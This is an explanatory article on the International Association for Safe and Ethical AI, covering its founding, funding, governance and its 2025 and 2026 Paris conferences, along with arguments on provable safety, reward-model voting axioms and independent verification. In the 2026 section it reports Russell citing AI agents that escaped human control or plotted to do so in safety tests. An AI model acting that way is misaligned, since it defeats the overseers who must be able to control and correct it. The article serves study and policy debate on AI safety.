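# The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and its Paris conferences

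## How the association was founded, governed and funded

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit membership organization that presses for rules on artificial intelligence, promotes research into safer systems and brings people in the field together. It began in 2024 and has held two conferences in Paris, the first at OECD headquarters in February 2025 and the second at UNESCO in February 2026. Its president is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

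The association's name joins two fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. AI ethics is work on the moral and social effects of AI, such as discrimination, privacy, labour, accountability and concentrated power. The fields overlap. For example, a chatbot that makes a child emotionally dependent on it is a problem for both. But their researchers have often disagreed about which harms deserve attention first.

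### From Bletchley Park to incorporation

The association developed during the same period as a series of intergovernmental meetings on AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later meetings took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 (the AI Action Summit) and New Delhi in 2026. IASEAI has no formal place in this series, but it held its first conference in Paris only days before the summit there.

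CDAC Network, a humanitarian network that later joined the association, traces the association's origins to the summit at Bletchley Park. By CDAC's account, momentum towards cooperation between governments stalled after the summit, and in May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell set out to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI". Mark Nitzberg became interim executive director in October 2024, according to *Mark Nitzberg*, a career profile on The Org. The association incorporated as a nonprofit the following month.

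"Stalled" is a little strong, because the Seoul summit took place in the same month the steering committee formed, and in November 2024 government bodies from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to work together on the science of AI safety. But its members describe themselves as technical organisations and answer to governments. None of them had the job of pressing those governments for binding rules, which is roughly the gap the association wanted to fill. Russell has also given a simpler reason for making the association international, which is that harms from AI cross borders. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that he argued this when introducing the association at a session on coordination between governments.

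### Why "guaranteed"

The association's mission is that AI systems "are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically", according to the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), a grant notice from the association's largest known funder. It pursues this aim through policy, research, public understanding and community-building. "Guaranteed" is an unusual word in the mission statement, and some partners use weaker wording. Purdue University's partner listing, *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, says only that AI systems should operate safely and ethically. CDAC Network keeps the stronger idea, referring to "provably safe and ethical AI".

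AI companies mostly rely on testing. They run a model through many prompts, pay people to attack it, fix the problems they find and release it. A guarantee, by contrast, is an argument, ideally a mathematical proof, that a system will not do some specified thing under stated conditions. Russell has spent much of his later career on this idea. The citation for his 2025 award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, quoted in AIhub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentions his work on the foundations of "provably beneficial AI".

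In a question session for members on 29 January 2026, Russell explained why testing does not satisfy him. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (Stellar Moments, 2026) is a machine-written summary of that session, so its wording and figures may not be exact, but the argument is clear. Other dangerous industries have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. The level of safety required depends on the harm. An AI that impersonates a human once a month might be tolerable, but for human extinction Russell suggested a limit of perhaps one chance in 100 million per year.

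Testing cannot show that a system meets a limit like that. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. That falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3, so $N$ trials without a failure show only that $p$ is below $3/N$, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in 100 million per year would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure. Even this assumes that the trials resemble later use, and Russell's point about attackers undermines the assumption, because malicious users look for prompts that nobody tried. A test flight would also be impossible for the airplane in an analogy Russell used at the 2025 conference. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* relates that he compared humanity to passengers about to board an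 airplane that must stay aloft forever, with no safety standards in place.

Companies object that no one knows how to give such guarantees for today's systems, and conclude that regulators should not ask for them. Russell answers that regulators would not accept this excuse for nuclear power stations or medicines. He compares the companies to an airline industry that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers, then tells the regulator that it cannot promise anything because it does not understand the birds. He agrees, though, that people cannot quantify the risk of large language models while they do not understand how the models work. He suggests that training a giant opaque network may be the wrong way to build AI. Taken literally, the association's mission may therefore require a different kind of AI from the one that every leading company sells. That is a much bigger demand than better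 testing, and a reader could support most of the association's policies without believing that it is necessary.

Russell's own comparisons suggest a weaker reading of "guaranteed", in which someone understands the system well enough to show that its risk is below an agreed limit. Inspectors pass buildings and regulators certify aircraft engines without a mathematical proof. They rely partly on tests, including long runs of an engine without failure. These tests are useful evidence because engineers understand loads and metals well enough to predict how the building or engine will behave in use.

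"Ethically" is harder to prove than "safely" on either reading, because a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and there is no agreed statement of fairness. In the January session, Russell gave the example of life insurance, where some countries let insurers charge men and women of the same age and health different prices and others forbid it. His research tries to avoid this difficulty by not fixing the values in advance. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, learn it by watching and asking, and defer to people because of that uncertainty. This might support a guarantee about how a machine treats the person it serves, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail when people disagree, which is much of what AI ethics is about.

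### Who decides

The board of directors, which includes Amir Banifatemi, is legally responsible for the association, as in any US nonprofit corporation. A small group of officers handles the day-to-day work. Stellar Moments gives Russell's title in January 2026 as "President pro tempore", or temporary president, and still lists Nitzberg as interim executive director, fifteen months after he took the post. Julia Irwin is interim associate executive director, and Loy Sheflott is general manager.

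Nitzberg is also executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded, a post he has held since 2017. The association's two leaders therefore also work together outside it, which probably made it quicker to set up. It also makes the association look, for now, more like a founder's project than a society run by its members.

The steering committee's task was to establish the association. According to CDAC Network, the Council now develops the association's positions and gives strategic guidance on community, research, policy and education. It works through committees and smaller working groups. Helen McElhinney, CDAC Network's executive director, sits on the-Community Committee and chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI systems are shaping decisions about them. The committee also includes Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace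 Institute, a British research body, and Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance. For 2026, the Council narrowed about fifty proposals to a short list of goals, including child protection and limits on autonomous weapons.

It is unclear whether members elect anyone. CDAC Network describes McElhinney's seat as an appointment but does not say who made it. The provisional titles suggest that the founders plan a more permanent arrangement. Until then, it is hard to say whom the leadership answers to besides the board, which matters because the association claims to speak for a wide public. In the January session, Russell aligned the association's position with that of "the vast majority of people", citing polls that show public worry about AI, though such polls do not give anyone a mandate to represent the public's view.

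### Members and Affiliates

Individuals join as members, and organisations join as Affiliates. The published counts vary:

| Account | Date | Members | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAC Network | undated | more than 2,000 | no figure |
| Summify | undated | "several thousand" | over 120 |
| Stellar Moments | January 2026 | no figure | 136 |

The middle row comes from Summify's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASAI)*, another machine-written summary. The two Affiliate counts may differ because the association was growing, but this is a guess, since the lower count is undated. The membership figures may also come from different dates, or from stricter and looser counts on the same date. Stellar Moments adds that the 136 Affiliates come from over 100 countries, which would mean that most of those countries have exactly one. More likely, the summary has combined the number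 of organisations with the number of countries that individual members come from. Summify gives "dozens of countries".

Affiliates range from CDAC Network, which works on disaster response, to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, a university centre. CDAC Network says Affiliates also come from industry. Its announcement describes affiliation as access to a worldwide community of researchers, policymakers and civil society groups, and mentions neither a fee nor an admission test. It is unclear whether joining currently commits anyone to much. That could change, since the proposals for 2026 include a principle on lethal autonomous weapons that would bind members, much as medical associations forbid doctors to take part in executions.

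### Who pays

Most of the association's traceable funding comes from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that funds and campaigns on extreme risks from powerful technologies. On 1 February 2025, days before the first conference, the institute published a notice recommending $1.85 million for the association. A second notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), followed on 17 July 2026 with another $1.95 million, bringing the total to $3.8 million. Both grants are for general support, so the association can spend them as it sees fit. The second grant may date from 2025, because the institute's *2025 Grants* lists the association among that year's recipients.

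Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile that draws on the institute's tax filings, lists a single payment of $1.5 million to the association, $350,000 less than the grant recommended in the first notice. The institute may have paid the rest in another tax year. Kindora dates the payment to 2025, while Impala, a database of charities, lists a grant of about that size in 2024.

Impala names a second funder for 2024, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research on catastrophic risk. It does not publish the amount, but its other figures allow an estimate. It counts two grants, with a median of $875,000 and a maximum of $1.5 million. The median of two numbers is their average, so the smaller grant must have been about $250,000. *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* identifies a third funder, Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs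 give away part of their wealth, but does not state the amount.

The association's total budget is unknown. Impala lists it as a US tax-exempt organization in San Diego but has no annual tax return from it, which would show income, spending and salaries. A return might also clarify what general support of this size pays for, since Stellar Moments reports that the association described itself in the January session as running entirely on volunteers. The money may go toward conferences, which are expensive, and "volunteers" may refer only to the Council and its committees, but no published accounts confirm either explanation.

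### How independent it is

The association claims independence mainly from companies. It refuses corporate gifts to keep its distance from the large technology firms, Stellar Moments reports. Its main funder, the Future of Life Institute, has a similar rule against donations from Big Tech, according to the institute's *Finances*. The institute is funded partly by an endowment from a large, unconditional gift that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. If both organizations follow their rules, money from the big AI companies does not reach the association directly or through its largest known backer.

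Employees of AI companies can influence the association's positions even if their employers give it no money. Employees of Microsoft and IBM have sat on the steering committee, and Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, is on the Council's Community Committee. So are Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, whom CDAC Network lists under Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The association can fairly answer that a body writing standards for AI needs people who know how companies build and sell it, and that an engineer or ethicist does not necessarily speak for her employer. Its policies, which a body controlled by industry would be unlikely to choose, are some evidence on its side. Russell wants AI companies to be legally liable for harm and to prove that they comply with safety rules before release, and he accuses their lobbyists of trying to gut the European Union's AI Act.

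The association is less clearly independent of its main donor, the Future of Life Institute. Max Tegmark has sat on the association's steering committee, and the institute's *Our people* lists him as its founder and chair. Kindora records that the institute also gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $365,000 to collaborate with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded and Nitzberg directs. None of this is improper, and young nonprofits often start with money from people who already know and trust the founders. No one has shown that the institute dictated a policy. But the institute, which has strong views about AI centred on extreme risks, provides more than nine-tenths of the money from grants whose size is known or can be worked out. If it stopped giving, the association would have to find most of that money elsewhere without turning to the companies whose funding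 it has pledged not to take.

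## The 2025 conference at the OECD and its call to action

The association held its first conference, IASEAI '25, on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Entry was free, but the organisers invited people based on a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Everyone else could watch a livestream. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists the organisation's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, among the speakers.

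The programme had more than 40 talks, according to *The path to safe, ethical AI*, an account by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research institute at the University of Toronto. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, lists tracks on global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and controlling real systems.

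Several of the best-known speakers opposed the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Max Tegmark preferred "tool AI", which helps people within narrow limits, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), a set of notes by an attendee. Tegmark wanted inspectors to examine models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Margaret Mitchell argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said there is "a clear technical path to misalignment", Forrester reports.

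Other talks covered harms that could occur without AGI. The journalist Maria Ressa described being targeted for her data-driven reporting, and Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs, warned that more efficient AI can increase total energy use because people then use it more. The economist Joseph Stiglitz connected these harms with the concerns about AGI by comparing AI to firms, which he argued are powerful artificial agents that societies create but whose interests differ from society's. He said regulation brings firms closer to the public interest but never fully aligns them with it, and he expected the same of AI.

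That conclusion is awkward for an association that wants guarantees. Benjamin Hilton of Britain's AI Safety Institute gave a talk on a more practical option, the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, borrowed from other high-risk industries, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It is close to the weaker reading of "guaranteed", which does not require a mathematical proof.

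### Hinton on understanding

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a remote keynote titled "What Is Understanding?" on the first day. He argued that large language models understand what they read and write. To critics who call them autocomplete, he replied that a model represents each word in a form that changes with the words around it, rather than storing sentences and playing them back. He compared words to flexible Lego blocks. In his view, a model can invent details and still understand, since people also rebuild their memories each time they recall them and get details wrong while keeping the gist.

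His other argument was that digital models can share knowledge much more efficiently than people can. Copies of a model have identical internal settings, so developers can train each copy on different data and then combine what the copies have learned. People have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to learn it again from those words. Hinton said that AI systems can synchronise trillions of bits at once, which makes it "no competition", and called the conclusion very scary.

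The argument about sharing is the stronger of the two, and it would hold even if models understood nothing. That models can pool what they learn is an engineering fact, while the similarity between their mistakes and people's is only weak evidence that the two work in similar ways. Pooled learning explains how a model could come to know more than any person, but whether such a model would be dangerous depends on what developers train it to do and on who can stop it.

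Hinton wanted scientists to settle whether AI understands, because people who get this wrong will misjudge what it can do. He compared the dispute to the early arguments over climate change. Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors who attended the conference, thinks the question matters much less. In an article for The Conversation, republished by the University of the Sunshine Coast as *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, he calls debates about whether AI is truly intelligent a distraction for practical purposes. People need a way to prevent a system from deceiving them or hacking a computer, whether or not it understands what it is doing. Salmon seems right about controls, but Hinton's question matters more for forecasting, since a government that thinks AI is just autocomplete will probably do little to prepare.

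### Hadfield on preparing before the rules are known

Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on law and AI, spoke on the closing panel. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, she agreed with a point often made against regulation, that nobody yet knows what rules to set for AI. But she concluded that governments should start building the capacity to respond now, so that they can act quickly once they know more.

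Her proposal separates setting limits on AI from building the capacity to enforce them, which people tend to conflate. Nobody yet knows enough to set a limit such as how much risk a model may pose. But a government can hire people to test models, or give an agency the legal power to demand information from a company, without that knowledge. This capacity also takes years to build, so a government that waits for the right standard will have nobody to enforce it.

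The argument works best against the objection that regulation is premature. It has less force against the objections that governments will misuse the capacity or that an agency with staff and powers will write unnecessary rules. Hadfield's answer, as far as SCTY's notes show, was to build AI regulation into existing legal and economic systems instead of adding a layer on top. Others on the panel disagreed about how much harm AI could do. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argued that even unlikely catastrophes deserve serious attention, while Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, resisted comparisons between AI and purely destructive technologies.

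### Micha on learning from people who disagree

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The computer scientist Evi Micha gave a talk on the fitting step, "Axioms for AI Alignment From Human Feedback". The paper of the same name, which Micha co-wrote (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), treats this step as an election in which the people are voters and the answers are candidates.

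The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. It gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers $a$. If the reward for $a$ is about 0.69 higher, the chance is two in three. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which is the same as minimising the sum of $\ln(1+e^{r(\text{loser})-r(\text{winner})})$ over all the comparisons. The method makes sense if people are imperfect judges of a single right answer, but it is harder to defend when they disagree because they value different things.

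A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it works from their features. Ge and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This restricts the possible rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight puts the last answer on top and a negative weight puts the first on top. No weight puts the middle answer on top, and four of the six possible rankings cannot be produced.

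"Linear social choice" is the study of voting under this restriction. Ge and colleagues test methods against two axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, it should get the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some attainable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should return that ranking.

They prove that BTL can violate both, as can a broad family of similar methods that add up convex penalties for disagreeing with voters.

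The proof uses six answers. Suppose the two features are detail and caution, and three people rank the answers from best to worst. Two of them choose A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, and the third chooses C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. The third person disagrees with the other two about fourteen of the fifteen pairs, but all three prefer C′ to C.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Reward under BTL | Reward with weights 0.25 and 1 |
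|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 1.500 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.475 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.250 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.225 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.025 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BTL gives detail a weight of about 0.42 and caution about 0.09, so C scores higher than C′, although nobody prefers C. The other comparisons cause this. The voters split two to one on A against B, B against C and A against C, so the best fit spaces these three answers almost evenly. Detail alone does that, since A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 of it, and caution gets little weight. But C′ beats C only on caution, and would score higher only if caution had more than twice the weight of detail. Because C and C′ are nearly identical, ranking them wrongly adds very little to the total penalty.

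Ge and colleagues propose a different method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It first counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote. Here A beats five, A′ four, B three, B′ two, C′ one and C none. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring remaining answer that some set of weights could put there, given the places already filled and every unanimous preference. In this example it returns the majority's ranking, which weights of 0.25 and 1 produce, as the last column shows. The condition about unanimous preferences has to be explicit because, although ordinary Copeland voting always satisfies it, no rule based only on which answer wins each pair can always do so under the linear restriction.

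These axioms provide only a modest kind of fairness because they don't protect minorities. In the example, the third person loses all fourteen disputed comparisons under either method. The new method also assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each person's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and allow a small correction to each answer's score. In a test on real preference data, the linear part of their reward broke the axioms 16% less often than linear BTL did. They also point out a wrong value in the 2024 proof, which is easy to correct.

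It is unclear how much this matters for commercial chatbots. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and did not try to outperform existing methods. They also note earlier work in which BTL respects unanimous preferences when rewards need not be linear. Still, the result is useful to an association concerned with both safety and ethics, because it shows that a company can fit its reward model perfectly and still get one that contradicts a preference shared by everyone it asked.

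### What the association asked for

Russell ended the conference with a ten-point call to action. Published accounts describe only about half of the points. The Schwartz Reisman Institute mentions three: recognising the significance of new developments in AI, preventing AI from disrupting institutions and society, and increasing publicly funded research. Later summaries add global cooperation and binding safety standards.

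Accounts also differ on the call to action's audience. The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists lawmakers, academics and the public, while the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), a report by an attendee from a US advocacy group, lists policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. Most of the known points require government action, because only governments can pass binding standards or raise public research budgets. Companies would have to meet the standards, and academics would do much of the research. Only the appeal to recognise how significant AI has become clearly applies to everyone.

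### What governments did at the summit

The AI Action Summit opened three days later at the Grand Palais, co-chaired by Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India. Sixty parties, including China, India, Japan and France, signed its closing Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, according to Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025). The text, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), describes the rapid development of AI as "a major paradigm shift" and commits participants to advancing the public interest and bridging digital divides. A note in the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) limits the statement to civil uses, which leaves out weapons.

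The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. The British government said the text had too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security (Knott, *Paris AI Summit summary*). The US vice-president, JD Vance, objected to regulation itself, putting pro-growth policies ahead of safety in his speech and warning that excessive rules could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also said that America would not accept other governments "tightening the screws" on its AI companies (Danaylov, 2025, *IASEAI'25 vs. The AI Action Summit*). Many people at IASEAI '25 could have made Britain's stated complaint that the text was too vague.

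The statement can't be confidently traced to any of the call's known points. The closest match is the call's appeal to recognise AI's significance, which resembles the statement's words about a paradigm shift, but by 2025 almost everyone was saying something similar. Both documents include support for international cooperation, as did the earlier summits. The statement's section on digital divides overlaps with the call's concern about social disruption, though unequal access to AI is a different problem from damage done by AI. The two clearly differ on binding standards. The Deccan Herald opinion piece *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* criticised governments for neither turning companies' voluntary commitments into mandatory safety tests nor setting a deadline for binding international law. The timing also makes influence unlikely, because diplomats usually negotiate such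 texts for weeks and the association issued its call on the Friday before the summit opened on Monday.

### Opportunity or safety

There is a good case for the summit's emphasis on opportunity. The meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul had focused narrowly on safety and included few participants, as RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out, whereas France modelled its event on the UN climate conferences. Participants came from more than 100 countries. Many of those countries have no leading AI company and little computing power, so the more immediate danger for them may be missing the benefits of AI or depending on foreign firms for them. Discussions covered independent access to AI, greener technology and global governance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025). Delay can also do harm, since patients cannot benefit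 from a useful medical tool while it waits for approval.

Much of this agenda also falls under AI ethics. IASEAI '25 also covered environmental damage and unequal access, so the summit neglected safety more than ethics. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* presents the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and lists "safe" and "secure" among the qualities signatories want AI to have. But a government can endorse these qualities without acting on them.

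Much of the detailed work on AI safety in Paris that week took place outside the Grand Palais. On 7 February, while IASEAI '25 was still going on in the same building, the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they apply a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. That morning, the OECD and Britain's AI Safety Institute held a session elsewhere in the city on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer should have to act. Such thresholds are closer to what Russell wants than anything in the summit's statement.

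Salmon, writing in the week of the summit, reported critics' complaint that it had sidelined safety in favour of commercial opportunities. He blamed five comforting myths for a wider disregard for safety among governments and the public. The myths are that AGI is only science fiction, that today's AI is harmless by comparison, that today's AI is too stupid to be hard to control, that regulation will be enough, and that the risk comes from the technology alone. In his view, the risk comes from the whole system of people, organisations and machines, including AI agents that interact with one another.

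This last point is his most useful, and also a problem for the association. A proof that one model behaves safely would not cover how thousands of them interact with each other and with careless users. At the conference, Chandler Smith, who works on cooperation between AI systems, made the related complaint that existing tests miss failures that emerge only when several agents interact.

The myths explain little about the summit, though. Vance argued that regulation would deprive America of an industry and its lead over other countries. He did not need to think that AI was stupid or that AGI was fiction to make that argument, and a person could accept all five of Salmon's corrections and still agree with it. To answer Vance, the association would have to show that safety rules would do less damage than he feared, or that an accident would harm the industry more than the rules would.

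## The 2026 conference at UNESCO and the association's policy goals

The association held its second conference, IASEAI '26, at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, a year after the first. UNESCO co-hosted it. The conference lasted three days instead of two, but the available attendance figures make it hard to tell how much bigger it was. According to Digital Watch, Russell told an audience in New Delhi on 20 February that over 1,300 people were coming. Forbes later reported more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, in an article excerpted in Fathom's *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Both figures may be right, since some people who register may not attend and some attendees are not researchers. For 2025, CDAC Network gives only "thousands of participants", which presumably includes people watching the livestream.

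Russell was in New Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth meeting in the intergovernmental series. While the Indian government promised "prosperity for all" at the summit, several hundred researchers, investors and campaigners held their own meetings next door. Peer (2026) reports in *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw* that almost everyone raised a hand when a moderator there asked who saw at least a 10% chance of humanity losing control of AI. People who travel to a safety meeting are already worried, so the vote is weak evidence of what experts in general think. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell warned the same week that the race could end in human extinction.

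The association also co-hosted a session in New Delhi on coordination between governments. Mathias Cormann of the OECD said there that developers should occasionally slow down, or even pause, to test and audit their systems. He also reported that twenty-five organisations in nine countries had used the OECD's framework, launched in Paris during IASEAI '25, to describe how they manage AI risks. These descriptions were self-reported, though, and much of IASEAI '26 was about who should check companies' practices.

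### Tests without consequences

Russell opened the Paris conference by asking the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was building something like AGI, had put tests in place, and then saw the systems "failing all those tests and behaving dangerously". He thinks this has already happened. He called the results "flashing warning signals" that should move policymakers to act, and his examples included AI agents escaping human control or plotting to do so, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says*.

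An aircraft that fails a certification test does not carry passengers, but a developer whose model fails a safety test can often treat the failure as something to fix or write up, and release the model anyway. Because testers design situations to provoke bad behaviour, a failure shows that a model can misbehave but not how often it will. If a developer has to show that a system will never do something, however, a single failure is enough to disprove it.

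Forbes also reported that the United States sent no meaningful delegation, according to *AI safety in Paris raised questions about global governance*, The Gentle Light's short summary of the article. The claim rests on the Forbes article alone, and "meaningful" is open to interpretation. Many people from American institutions took part, including Dean Ball, a former White House technology official. An official absence would fit US policy, and the United States had announced in July 2025 that it was leaving UNESCO. However, governments do not usually send delegations to conferences of professional societies like this one.

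### Who watches the watchers?

In 2025 Gillian Hadfield argued that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI before they know what the rules should be. At IASEAI '26 she presented a design, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which the US nonprofit Fathom describes in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. IVOs were the subject of "Who Watches the Watchers?", a full-day workshop that Hadfield and Fathom's Bri Treece had proposed, according to Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*.

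The government first sets a required outcome, for instance that a chatbot not encourage teenagers to harm themselves. It then licenses private expert bodies to check whether products achieve that outcome, and lets those bodies work out how to test for it. A developer that passes gets benefits such as legal certainty, some protection from lawsuits or easier insurance. The government does not have to keep up with every technical change, and the verifiers compete to offer better tests.

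Panellists thought better tests were badly needed. A typical evaluation tries a few prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of turns of conversation, because earlier turns change how the model behaves. Evaluators also tend to test for harms they already know how to measure. The market for such work has grown slowly. Developers are not yet asking for much independent checking, and investors hesitate to fund verifiers without evidence that the business can scale.

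Competition could also make the tests worse. A developer that chooses and pays its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities while the sellers paid their fees. Fathom expects competition to raise standards instead. That probably depends on whether the government inspects the verifiers and withdraws licences from bad ones. To do so, the government would need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

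The afternoon exercise addressed this problem. According to the plan, participants would negotiate an oversight partnership in a field such as healthcare or finance, write rules on conflicts of interest and reporting, and then test them against a system failure or a dispute between the partners. Fathom reports a consensus at the workshop that a market of verifiers is needed, but it ran the event and campaigns for the idea. Hadfield is more guarded about markets. She and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, drawing on the history of railways, finance and the internet, that private governance cannot do everything a government can.

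### Scoring governments

A panel on AI, human values and social norms looked at governments as well as products. According to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, April Yoder presented the 2025 edition of the AI and Democratic Values Index, in which the Center for AI and Digital Policy compares countries' AI policies, and Nathan Walker presented a separate AI & Human Rights Index. Researchers can compare policies without access to a company's models, and can use the comparisons to embarrass a government that signs a declaration, such as the one at the 2025 Paris summit, and then does nothing.

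The weakness of such comparisons is that a law is easier to score than its enforcement. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had warned in New Delhi a few days earlier that rules without an agency to enforce them are strong only on paper.

On the same panel, Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS, a group that supports the use of video in human rights work, spoke about how AI-generated footage affects journalism and human rights reporting. People can mistake fake footage for real, and a government accused of an abuse can dismiss genuine footage as AI-generated. Tushita Jha argued that researchers should aim to amplify human abilities instead of building intelligent agents. Bengio and Tegmark had taken a similar position in 2025, when they favored "tool AI".

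### Five goals for 2026

Accounts of IASEAI '26 mention no closing statement like the 2025 call to action, although Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* describes an emphasis on international red lines. The nearest thing to a list of demands is the set of policy goals from the members' session on 29 January, which Stellar Moments summarises. There are five:

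- a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine or a person
- privacy for conversations with AI, so that companies neither share them nor train on them
- limits on lethal autonomous weapons
- behavioural red lines, which are rules naming things an AI system must never do
- protection of children from emotional dependence on AI

The right to know has two versions. In the January session, it meant knowing whether the other party in a conversation is human. A company can satisfy this with a clear notice, and the European Union's AI Act already contains a similar duty. Helen McElhinney's working group has a harder task because it deals with AI-influenced decisions about people. Someone refused emergency aid may never see the system that ranked the applications, and the official who signed the refusal may not know how much the ranking affected the decision. A notice on a screen does not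 help in that case, so the agency would have to record where it used AI and tell the people affected.

Privacy conflicts to some extent with the red lines. If a model must never advise on biological weapons, its developer has a reason to scan conversations for people seeking such advice. At the conference, Marko Grobelnik of the Jožef Stefan Institute stressed real-time monitoring, which raises the same problem. The privacy goal as stated forbids sharing and training but does not forbid scanning, so an automatic filter that keeps no records might satisfy both the goal and the red lines. However, a developer that wanted to study attacks over several weeks would have to keep some conversations.

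The association is considering a principle on weapons that would bind its own members. There is some evidence that refusal by professionals can work. Russell told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard's *AI risks*, that Google's earlier policy against AI weapons came about because its employees revolted. But he was speaking in February 2025 because Google appeared to have backed away from that policy, so employees may not be able to hold a company to such a promise for long.

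The rule for children is the hardest to word. Children grow attached to toys and fictional characters without harm, so a rule against attachment would be too broad. A regulator could more easily ban particular chatbot features, such as pleading with a child not to log off, than measure dependence after it has developed.

### Why fines come too late

Russell wants developers to prove before release that they respect the red lines. The alternative is to let them release what they like, then fine them or let victims sue if something goes wrong. Fines and lawsuits work well for moderate harms, because a company that expects to pay for damage will spend money to avoid it.

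Fines work badly for very large harms, and nobody could collect one after human extinction. Suppose a company is worth $W$ and its product has a probability $p$ of causing harm $H$. If $H$ is greater than $W$, the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $pW$ instead of $pH$. A company worth $1 trillion that risks a $10 trillion disaster bears a tenth of the expected cost, and has too little reason to prevent it. Russell has disasters of this size in mind. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he describes an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, and a small engineered pandemic.

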